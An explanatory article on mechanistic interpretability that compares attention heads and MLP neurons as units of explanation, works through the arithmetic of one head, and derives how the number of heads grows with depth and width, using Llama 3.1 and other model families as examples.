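# Attention heads as the unit of interpretation in transformer language models, and how their number grows with depth and width

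## What attention heads and neurons are, and why a unit must be chosen

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention heads carry information between positions in the text. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately and contain small units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations, have studied both heads and neurons, but disagree about which, if either, is the better basic unit for an explanation.

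A whole model is too much to explain at once, so interpretation needs a smaller unit. Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights Meta has published, is small by current standards but consists of about eight billion numbers. Training set their values, and nobody can read them like the lines of a program. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. When a test fails, either the guess or the division into parts was wrong, so a poor division can undermine the later steps. They want to carve the network "at its joints", and they regard the parts that the architecture supplies (neurons, heads, whole layers) as the naive answer. Judging that answer requires knowing what these parts compute, which is not in dispute because the transformer's designers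 specified it.

### One transformer layer

At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, d. In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which depends only on which token it is. Every layer then adds to it twice, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

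h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here Attn(h) is the combined output of the layer's heads and MLP(h′) is the output of its MLP layer. After any layer, the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

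*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components "read" from the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix, and "write" to it by adding a vector. Because both operations are linear, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single number in the vector, such as the seventeenth, to mean something on its own. Researchers call this having no privileged basis.

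Neurons also have to share the residual stream's dimensions, because there are far more neurons than dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream, and as many again will read from it.

The model normalises the stream's vector to a standard size before each read, which complicates the sum. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, most of this operation folds into the neighbouring matrices and leaves a single scale factor. The contributions still add up, but the scale depends on the input.

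### The steps of one head

A head has four learned weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Suppose the text is three tokens long, and consider what one head computes at the third position.

The head multiplies the third position's stream vector by W_Q to get a query, and the vectors at all three positions by W_K to get three keys. Queries and keys have the same length, the head dimension d_head, which is 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of d_head, about 11.3, to keep the numbers moderate. Suppose the three resulting scores are 2, 0 and 0.

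The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 9.39. The weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (the extra hundredth is rounding). Researchers would say that the third position attends mostly to the first. Softmax widens gaps between scores, so scores of 4, 0 and 0 would have given 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. It also makes the weights sum to one for any scores, so a head always attends to something.

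W_V produces a third kind of vector, the value, at each position. Values too have 128 entries, but pretend for a moment that they have two, and that the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The head adds them up in proportion to the weights and gets (0.79, 0.21). Last, W_O expands this result from the head dimension to the full width of the stream, and the model adds it in at the third position. For position i in general:

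weight A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_head)

result r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

output at i = W_O r_i

The sums run over position i and all earlier positions. A mask blocks later positions because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token.

A large attention weight is, on its own, weak evidence that a head matters. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that attention weights don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply, so a weight of 0.79 on a value vector close to zero has almost no effect.

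Attention heads are the only part of the network where one position affects another. Without them, a transformer can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that such a transformer is roughly a table of common token pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

### Why heads count as separate parts

Most code, and the original transformer paper, present the last step differently. There the layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. On that description the heads look like slices of a single operation, and it would be odd to study one alone. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are the same. Cut the large matrix into one block of columns per head, and

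W_O [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

For example, suppose two heads produce the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying the matrix by the stacked vector (3, 5) gives (13, 5). Multiplying each head's number by its own column gives (3, 0) and (10, 5), which also add up to (13, 5). Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

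Each head adds its own term to the residual stream, so a researcher can delete one head's term without changing the others in that layer. Ferrando and colleagues write the final logits as the unembedding matrix applied to the sum of the embedding, every head's output and every MLP layer's output. One can therefore calculate how much a given head added directly to the logit of, say, "Paris".

The word "directly" matters because heads run independently only within a layer. A later head reads a stream that earlier heads have changed, so deleting an early head alters what the later ones compute. Additivity also doesn't show that each head has its own job. Elhage and colleagues mention that one head may give a token no weight because another head already covers it, and a job may be spread over several heads that also do other things (attention superposition). The algebra justifies examining a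 head in isolation, but it doesn't show that the head will make sense on its own.

### The two halves of a head

The four matrices of a head only ever act in pairs. Leaving aside the scaling and the treatment of word order, the score between positions i and j is

x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

where x_i and x_j are the stream vectors. Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K matters to it. Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head the QK circuit, and it settles which positions the head attends to. The other half, the OV circuit, is the product W_O W_V, and it settles what an attended position contributes and how the head writes it.

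They use a thought experiment to justify treating the halves separately. A model with only attention layers is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. Freezing the patterns removes the softmax, so if normalisation is ignored, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, which is easy to break into parts.

The division also predicts a particular kind of mistake, which Elhage and colleagues found in trained one-layer models. To produce "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", a head can learn to attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep" (the QK circuit), and to raise the probability of "mind" and "bay" when it attends to "keep" (the OV circuit). But the OV circuit has no information about whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it raises both continuations in both cases, and the model also gives extra probability to "keep in bay" and "keep at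 mind". These are toy models with no MLP layers, and a larger model presumably compensates for many such errors elsewhere. Still, the algebra predicts this error and the trained weights show it, which is decent evidence that the two circuits describe something real. In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues also found heads combining across layers into induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before.

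In Llama 3.1 8B, a head's OV circuit is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with almost 17 million entries, but its rank, the number of independent directions a linear map can carry, is at most 128. This is because the matrix is the product of two thin matrices, with about one million entries between them, and everything that passes through it must pass through a vector of 128 numbers. Out of 4,096 directions in the stream, a head can therefore copy from at most 128 and write to at most 128. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads with such small subspaces can easily write to different parts of the stream and never interact.

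### A neuron beside a head

A neuron is much simpler. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, define it as a pair of weight vectors, one for reading and one for writing. (They call these the key and value weights, which have nothing to do with the keys and values of attention.) The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its reading vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. The outcome is a single number, its activation. The MLP layer then multiplies each neuron's writing vector by its activation and adds them all up:

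MLP(x) = Σ_u n_u w_u

A neuron with activation 3 adds three times its writing vector. The activation can only scale that vector, so the neuron's output has rank one. Llama's MLP layers use a gated variant in which each neuron has two reading vectors and multiplies the values they produce, but the activation is still a single number that scales a single writing vector.

Over a text of ten tokens, a neuron yields ten numbers. A head yields 55 attention weights, one for each position paired with itself or an earlier one, and ten output vectors that can point anywhere in a space of up to 128 dimensions. Listing the passages on which a neuron is most active is at least a reasonable start at explaining it. Explaining a head requires saying both where it attends and what it copies from there, and an account of the attention pattern covers only the first. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*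 (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026), for example, replaces the attention patterns of heads with short Python programs but leaves the heads' value and output weights unchanged.

The architecture defines the boundaries of both neurons and heads, but in different ways. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixed neurons together would change what the model computes. Neurons therefore form a privileged basis, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream. Within a head, one could rotate the 128 entries of the value vectors and undo the rotation in W_O without changing the model's output. The choice of individual entries is therefore arbitrary, but the boundary between heads is fixed because each head has its own softmax and so its own attention pattern. In some models, including Llama, several heads share one set of key and value weights (grouped-query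 attention), but each head keeps its own queries and therefore its own pattern.

Surveys often rank attention heads above neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) introduces the head as "a level up from the individual neuron", and Hayes and colleagues list neurons, heads and whole models as levels of granularity. A head is much larger than a neuron. At Llama 3.1 8B's dimensions, a head with four matrices of its own would have about 2.1 million weights, against some 12,000 for a neuron. But by Feldhus and Kopf's own definitions, the neurons are all in the MLP layers and the heads are all in the attention layers. Heads are therefore not made of neurons, and understanding every neuron in a model would not explain even one head. Calling heads a "higher level of abstraction" is accurate only in the sense that one description covers more weights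 and richer behaviour. Heads do not summarise what neurons do, and a complete account of the heads would still leave the neurons' contribution unexplained.

### Features, superposition and tests of cause

Heads and neurons are places where computation happens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes these units, which are coordinates that the architecture provides, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables that the model uses. A feature is usually a direction in the model's activations that stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a feature. Its strength must predict that the concept is present, and changing its strength must change the behaviour connected with that concept.

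The choice of unit is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. A flat plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to each other if some overlap is acceptable. A space with thousands of dimensions can fit a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at the same time.

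Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic units that researchers observe, and Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

If this account is right, a sparse autoencoder might recover the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. For the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about 65,000 to 524,000 candidate features at a single layer, which has 32 heads.

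To show that a unit matters, whichever kind they choose, researchers must intervene on it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see how the model's output changes. Activation patching replaces the component's output with its value on a different input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy". Replacing one MLP layer's output with its output from a run on "Paris is in" changes the prediction to "France", so that output must carry some information about which country the city is in. Both methods have drawbacks. Setting an output to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, and later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes the missing component look less important than it was.

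A circuit is the part of a model's computational graph that produces one behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The choice of unit determines what the nodes are. The QK and OV circuits share the name, but each is only half of one head.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes how varied the objects of explanation have become, and asks what a result about any of them establishes. Three proposed units have received the most research. The first is the attention head, which Hayes and colleagues argue strikes a balance between neurons, which are detailed but generalise poorly, and whole-model analyses, which hide the specific circuits, because heads often follow linguistic patterns that one can name. The second is the neuron, which has the advantages of a privileged basis and only one output number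 to explain. Sharkey and colleagues doubt both, because heads turn out to be polysemantic just as neurons do, and a representation may be spread over several heads or even several layers. The third proposal is therefore to learn units that cut across heads instead of using the architecture's own divisions. However, a researcher has to train a second network to find such units, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to apply sparse dictionaries to something spread over several heads.

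## How many heads a model has: Llama 3.1 8B and growth with depth and width

Anyone can count a model's heads from its published dimensions, without training a second network or even running the model. Meta lists the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and each layer has 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons. The totals are

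32 layers × 32 heads = 1,024 heads

32 layers × 14,336 neurons = 458,752 neurons

or 448 neurons for every head.

Most designers set the head dimension by splitting the width evenly among the heads of a layer, which gives each of Llama's heads 4,096 / 32 = 128 dimensions. The mathematics doesn't require an even split. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, call it an arbitrary choice made in the original transformer paper and kept in most later models.

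### Query heads and key-value heads

The heads in Llama 3.1 8B share their W_K and W_V in groups of four, using grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced. Meta therefore also gives a figure of 8 key-value heads per layer. Counting these instead of query heads would give 8 × 32 = 256 heads for the whole model.

Sharing keys and values between heads saves memory during text generation, when the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. For every token, Llama 3.1 8B stores one key and one value per key-value head in each layer, which comes to 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers. At 128,000 tokens, roughly the longest text it accepts, it stores 8.4 billion numbers, more than it has weights. If all 32 heads in a layer had their own keys and values, it would store four times as many.

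Researchers still usually count query heads, because heads that share keys can attend to different positions. Suppose two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring scaling, a head with the query (4, 0) gets scores of 4 and 0 and puts 98% of its attention on the first token. Another head in the same group, with the query (0, 4), puts 98% on the second. Each head also has its own W_O, so the two can write what they copy in different directions.

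However, sharing ties the four heads in a group together. They can copy only from the same 128 directions of the residual stream, and an intervention on the shared weights changes all four. Someone studying what a layer can read from an earlier token might reasonably prefer the figure of 256.

Performance also gives some support to counting query heads. In models of 1.2 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that adding query heads improved predictions more than adding the same number of key-value heads, though both added the same number of weights. They suggest that a model benefits more from extra patterns of attention than from extra room to store information about each token. Designers can also make query heads share keys and values after training. *GQA* does this by averaging the key and value matrices of the old heads, then continuing training for a small fraction of the original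 run. The query heads remain separate.

### Where the parameters are

In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the W_Q matrices of the 32 heads together have 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, and the W_O matrices have the same number. The shared key matrices together have a quarter as many, about 4.2 million, as do the shared value matrices. The total is 41.9 million weights per layer, or 1.34 billion over 32 layers.

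Each neuron has three vectors with 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights in total, so all 458,752 neurons have 5.64 billion weights. The rest of the model is almost entirely the embedding and unembedding matrices, which each have a vector of 4,096 numbers for every one of about 128,000 tokens.

| Part of Llama 3.1 8B | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1.34 billion | 17% |
| MLP layers | 5.64 billion | 70% |
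| Embedding and unembedding | 1.05 billion | 13% |
| Total | 8.03 billion | 100% |

A full account of the 1,024 heads would therefore cover about a sixth of the model's weights. If each unit took an hour to study, one researcher would need about six months of working days for the heads and more than two centuries for the neurons. But a head, including its portion of the shared matrices, has about 1.3 million weights, roughly 107 times as many as a neuron.

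The heads' share of the weights also understates their share of the computation when the text is long. Chen and colleagues estimate the arithmetic for one new token as two operations per weight, plus a term for comparing queries with keys and adding up values, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first part is about 16 billion operations, while the second grows from about half a billion at 1,000 tokens to 67 billion at 128,000. Near the model's maximum length, attention to earlier tokens therefore accounts for around four fifths of the arithmetic.

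### How the count grows

For any model that divides its width evenly among its heads,

total heads = L × d / d_head

where L is the depth, d the width and d_head the head dimension. For Llama 3.1 8B this is 32 × 4,096 / 128 = 1,024.

Parameters grow differently. In the standard design without sharing, the attention matrices of one layer have 4d² weights. An MLP layer with 4d neurons, each with one reading and one writing vector, has 8d². Ignoring the embeddings, the whole model has

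N ≈ 12 × L × d²

parameters. Llama's gated neurons and shared keys change the 12 to 13 in the 8B model, which makes no difference to the argument. Doubling the depth doubles both the heads and the parameters. Doubling the width doubles the heads but quadruples the parameters, because every head and neuron must now read and write vectors twice as long.

Now suppose that designers keep d_head fixed and increase depth in step with width, so that L = c × d for some constant c. Then

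N ≈ 12c × d³

total heads = (c / d_head) × d²

so the width grows as the cube root of the parameters, and the number of heads grows as N to the power 2/3. A model with eight times the parameters has four times the heads. The number of neurons grows at the same rate as long as each MLP layer widens in proportion to d.

Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models on one general design, so they can be used to test how the number of heads grows with depth and width. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the dimensions used to calculate the totals below.

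| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Head dimension | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Total heads | 1,024 | 5,120 | 16,128 |
| Distinct key-value sets | 256 | 640 | 1,008 |
| Total neurons | 458,752 | 2,293,760 | 6,709,248 |
| Neurons per head | 448 | 448 | 416 |

The largest model has about 50 times the parameters of the smallest. The 2/3-power rule predicts about 14 times as many heads, and the actual figure is 15.75. For the 70B model, it predicts 4.3 times as many heads as the smallest model, and the actual figure is 5.

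The two errors have different causes. Between 8B and 405B, depth and width both grew about fourfold, as the derivation assumes, but the parameters grew by less than it assumes. This is because the embeddings grow only with width, so their share of the parameters falls from 13% in the smallest model to 1% in the largest, and because the largest model has slightly fewer neurons relative to its width. Between 8B and 70B, depth grew 2.5 times while width only doubled, and added depth brings more heads per parameter than added width.

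The number of key-value sets grows much more slowly, because Meta kept 8 per layer at every size. Four query heads share each set in the 8B model, and 16 do in the 405B model. The choice between counting query heads and counting key-value sets therefore changes the total more as models grow.

Researchers disagree about whether depth should grow in step with width. In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) analysed a simplified transformer without softmax, normalisation or the MLP's nonlinear function. They proved that adding layers increases the model's capacity to relate its inputs far more than adding width does, but only up to a depth that grows with the logarithm of the width. Beyond that depth, layers and width contribute about equally. They found the predicted transition in real networks of 6 to 48 layers, and extrapolated from these to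 estimate that the best trillion-parameter model would have 95 layers and a width of about 30,000.

With a head dimension of 128, the trillion-parameter design that Levine and colleagues recommended in 2020 would have about 22,000 heads. Scaling Llama 3.1 405B up to the same size by the two-thirds rule gives about 29,000. Between the designs that Levine and colleagues recommend for 6.7 billion and one trillion parameters, the number of heads grows roughly as N to the power 0.56, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent is a half if designers only widen a model, one if they only deepen it, and somewhere in between if they do both. Meta evidently did not follow the 2020 recommendation, since its 405B model is deeper than the recommended trillion-parameter one. An exponent of two thirds describes the Llama family fairly well, but other families could follow a different curve.

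The number of heads also depends on head dimension, so a larger model can have fewer heads than a similar smaller one. Hayes and colleagues worked with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 704 heads, and Llama 3.2 3B, which has almost three times the parameters but only 672 heads. TinyLlama has 22 layers and a width of 2,048, while Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and a width of 3,072. TinyLlama has more heads because its head dimension is 64, half that of Llama 3.2 3B. With a head dimension of 128, TinyLlama would have only 352 heads.

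### Why the head dimension stays fixed

The derivation depends on designers widening a model by adding heads rather than enlarging existing ones. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, note that in most families of open-weight models, larger members have more heads of the same size. The research offers good reasons to avoid very small heads, but weaker reasons for stopping at 128 dimensions.

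The case against small heads goes back to *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020). At the time, designers commonly fixed the width and varied the number of heads, so adding heads made each one smaller. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that a head whose dimension is at least the number of tokens in the text can produce any attention pattern with positive attention weights, provided the tokens' vectors are linearly independent. If the dimension is smaller than the number of tokens, there are some texts for which the head cannot produce certain patterns, whatever its learned parameters.

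Their example has a head dimension of one and two tokens, represented by the single numbers 1 and 0. The head computes the second token's query by multiplying 0 by a learned weight, so the query is 0. Both of its scores are then 0, and softmax gives each token an attention weight of 0.5. No choice of learned weights can make the second token attend more to one token than to the other. The proof concerns attention without a mask, but the same difficulty arises with a mask. A larger head dimension gives the head more independent ways to match queries with keys, which eases such restrictions.

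They also tested the effect on BERT-large, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They compared versions with 8, 16 and 32 heads per layer, whose head dimensions were 128, 64 and 32. All three had 336 million parameters. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the F1 score (which measures overlap with the correct answer) fell from 90.89 to 90.61 to 90.45 as the number of heads rose. The decline fits the theory, since most of BERT's training used texts of 128 tokens, but it is less than half a point.

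Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed setting the head dimension equal to the length of the text, which was feasible at 128 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B accepts texts up to about a thousand times as long as its head dimension, so the theorem's restriction applies to all of its heads, yet the model works well. Evidently a language model can do without at least some of the patterns that a small head cannot produce. The theorem gives a reason to avoid shrinking heads, but it cannot explain why a head dimension of 128 is enough.

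A second part of their proposal has lasted better. They separated the head dimension from the width, so that a designer could add heads without making each one smaller. Chen and colleagues used the same freedom in 2025 to measure what additional heads are worth. They kept the head dimension at 64, varied the number of heads per layer, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The results closely followed a power law plus a constant. For their 1.2-billion-parameter size, with n heads in each layer,

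loss = 0.301 × n^(−0.227) + 2.622

By this formula, the loss is about 2.81 with 8 heads per layer, 2.76 with 32 and 2.72 with 128. Going from 8 to 32 adds 24 heads per layer and lowers the loss by about 0.05, while going from 32 to 128 adds 96 and lowers it by less than 0.04. Each additional head lowers the loss by less than the one before, and adding heads does not reduce the constant term.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula for several model sizes, and the curves cross at around 8,000 heads per layer, beyond which the larger model would be worse. They take this as a sign that the law breaks down somewhere before that point. Few models have more than 128 heads per layer, so the problem is mostly theoretical. A more important limitation is that adding heads in these experiments also added parameters, so the improvement is not due to the number of separate heads alone. Because every head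 had the same size, the law also cannot show whether 64 is a good size.

Diminishing returns matter most when texts are long, because every head adds to the work of looking up earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter model that had 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer with a 1.8-billion-parameter model that had 8 query heads and 1 key-value head. They trained both on 20 billion tokens in sequences of ordinary length, then on a billion tokens in sequences of 128,000. The model with fewer heads was nearly as good at common-sense questions (45.5% against 45.7%) and better at finding a planted fact in texts of 16,000 tokens (46.0% against 30.4%). It also generated text about 60% faster at the longest length. A model with more parameters elsewhere can evidently manage with a quarter of the query heads per layer.

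*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026), however, reports that doubling the number of heads while keeping the store of keys and values the same size raised the loss in all three attention designs tested. In *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, Fokoué (2026) derives a statistical trade-off in which more heads average out errors but smaller heads make coarser estimates. The derivation assumes independent data and heads that do not overlap.

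None of this settles whether to divide a fixed number of attention weights into many small heads or fewer large ones. Tokui and colleagues tested this directly in October 2026. They trained models of 0.6 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, varying the number and size of the heads while keeping the total number of attention weights the same. The 3-billion-parameter models had 32 heads of dimension 128, 16 of 256 or 8 of 512. The 0.6-billion-parameter models had half as many heads at each dimension. Only a quarter of the layers used these heads. The other layers used sliding-window attention, in which each head could attend only to the most recent 512 tokens.

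Training began with 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then used 8 billion in sequences of 262,144 to adapt the models to long texts. Tokui and colleagues then ran RULER, a set of 13 tasks that mostly require a model to find or combine information scattered through a long text. They averaged the scores over seven lengths from about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens.

| Head dimension | 0.6B model | 3B model | 3B model after instruction training |
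|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 |

The widest heads did best at both sizes and at every length. The 0.6B scores are averages of three runs that varied by 4 to 8 points, and Tokui and colleagues trained each 3B model only once. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to have produced the same ordering in all three columns.

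Two further variants of the small model widen either the queries and keys or the values, but not both. The variant with wide queries and keys scored 37.8, while the one with wide values scored 31.3, no better than the model with narrow heads throughout. The extra dimensions therefore seem to matter more for finding the right position than for copying its contents. This agrees with the bottleneck that Bhojanapalli and colleagues described, which also concerns queries and keys.

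Better attention is probably only part of the explanation. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training of the 0.6B models with all the W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O matrices frozen. This training changed the scores by −0.01, +3.97 and +7.35 points for head dimensions of 128, 256 and 512. Training the attention matrices as well added about two points in each case. Most of the additional gain from wide heads during this stage therefore came from changes in the embeddings and MLP layers, which apparently adapt better when the heads are wide.

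In the same experiment, Tokui and colleagues counted retrieval heads, which attend to the needed piece of information in a long text and copy it. They used an existing test that scores each head on how often it does this, and counted heads that scored at least 0.1. After long-text training, the 0.6B models averaged 7.0 retrieval heads out of 96 with a head dimension of 128, 8.3 out of 48 with 256, and 6.3 out of 24 with 512. These totals exclude the sliding-window layers. Cutting the total number of heads fourfold barely changed the number of retrieval heads.

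Designers who compared head sizes by the loss in the first stage of training, or by short-text tests, would have had little reason to move away from 128. The head dimension made little difference to that loss, and the 3B models averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5 on eight short-text tests, with no clear trend. Tokui and colleagues stopped at 512 because larger sizes would need better methods for computing attention efficiently. The usual size looks like a convention that works adequately, and designers could abandon it if long texts became the priority. With heads of dimension 512 and the same degree of sharing, Llama 3.1 8B would have 256 heads and the same number of weights as it has now.

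### Models that depart from the pattern

Some designers have already moved to fewer, wider heads. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes one such change in a model of 744 billion parameters. The model uses multi-head latent attention, which replaces separate keys and values with one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token, shared by all heads. During generation, each head has to compare its query with all 576 numbers, where an ordinary head would compare 128, so each head needs more computation. The developers raised the head dimension from 192 to 256 and cut the number of heads by a third, which reduced the computation needed for generation and kept the number of parameters about the same. In their tests, the new version performed as well as the old one.

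They also remark that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with this type of attention, has a head count chosen to suit one chip, the H800, and that this count is wrong for other hardware. So the count may reflect what a chip computes efficiently, and researchers should be careful about reading it as the number of jobs a model has to do.

GLM-5 also breaks the link between parameters and heads because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Adding experts adds neurons and parameters but no heads, so these models can have far more neurons per head than the 448 in Llama 3.1 8B. GLM-5 has twice the parameters of its predecessor, GLM-4.5, but fewer layers. *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another mixture-of-experts model, has 21 billion parameters and 24 layers of 64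 heads. Its total of 1,536 heads is about a fifth below what the two-thirds rule would predict from Llama 3.1 8B.

In other models, the number of heads varies from layer to layer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) describes Google's Gemma-4-31B as having 60 layers, some with 32 heads and others with 64, depending on whether the layer attends to nearby tokens or to the whole text. Multiplying the number of layers by the heads in any one layer therefore gives the wrong total, and the heads must be added up layer by layer.

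Heads are harder to count in hybrid models, because only some of their layers use ordinary attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. A Kimi Delta Attention layer keeps a table of fixed size instead of a list of earlier keys and values, so the memory it needs stays the same however long the text becomes. For each new token, the layer looks up the value that the table currently associates with the token's key, compares it with the token's actual value, and writes in the difference. Older contents of the table gradually fade.

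Much larger models now use the same kind of layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that most of Kimi K3's layers are of this kind, whereas its trillion-parameter predecessor used softmax attention in every layer.

These layers also have heads, but the heads don't use softmax, so they have no set of weights over earlier tokens that adds up to one. A researcher cannot describe them by listing where they attend, as one can for Llama's heads. If Llama 3.1 8B had the same three-to-one arrangement, with 32 heads in every layer, only 8 of its 32 layers and 256 of its 1,024 heads would use softmax.

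## The case for the attention head

Attention heads were among the first parts of language models that researchers explained in detail. Elhage and colleagues concentrated on heads in 2021 because they made much faster progress with them than with neurons. They could rarely form even a first hypothesis about a neuron. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of phrases with similar meanings. Hayes and colleagues place the head between the neuron and the whole model, and observe that "heads often track linguistic patterns that can be assigned definitive roles". Feldhus and Kopf put it a level above the neuron and describe each head as "a specialist that learns to focus on different parts of the input sequence".

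Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that move information between positions. A model therefore cannot repeat a name or match a verb to a distant subject unless some head carries information from the earlier token. An explanation of any behaviour that depends on context can start with the heads, and it is incomplete if it leaves them out.

Each head also adds its own term to the residual stream, so researchers can measure its contribution separately. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these contributions while a model looked up information in a long text. In each layer, a few heads added a lot to the logit of the correct answer and many added almost nothing, although all of them read the same stream. The outputs of whole layers changed only gradually with depth, without clear boundaries. Tan and colleagues then designed a model that kept softmax attention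 only in the heads that mattered for retrieval and gave the others a mechanism that needs less computation. With one softmax head for every seven others, the model handled long texts as well as a design that kept softmax attention in a quarter of its layers. If dividing a model into heads helps engineers decide what to keep, the division probably follows real differences in function.

A head's attention pattern is also easy to inspect. It is a table of weights whose rows and columns are labelled with the tokens of the sentence, and a person can often guess the head's rule by looking at it. Because attention patterns always relate tokens to tokens, they can also be compared directly between separately trained models. By contrast, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) notes that two hidden units can be swapped without changing what a network does, so their numbering means nothing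 from one training run to the next.

Models also have hundreds of times fewer heads than neurons. One person could at least read a description of every head in Llama 3.1 8B, although each description would have to cover a much larger part of the model.

Supporters of heads also argue that similar heads appear in different models, so work on one model carries over to the next. The architecture cannot guarantee this because the similarity depends on training. The evidence has to come from trained models, beginning with the very small ones that Elhage and colleagues analyzed.

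### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text reads "Priya Nair phoned. Later Priya", and each name is one token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in different layers can together predict "Nair":

1. At "Nair", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token. It adds a vector to the stream there that identifies the previous token as "Priya".
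2. At the second "Priya", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from "Priya". Its keys depend on the directions that the previous-token head writes to, so the key at "Nair" matches the query and the head attends to "Nair".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Nair".

Here one head's output changes another head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. It requires at least two layers. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and has little effect.

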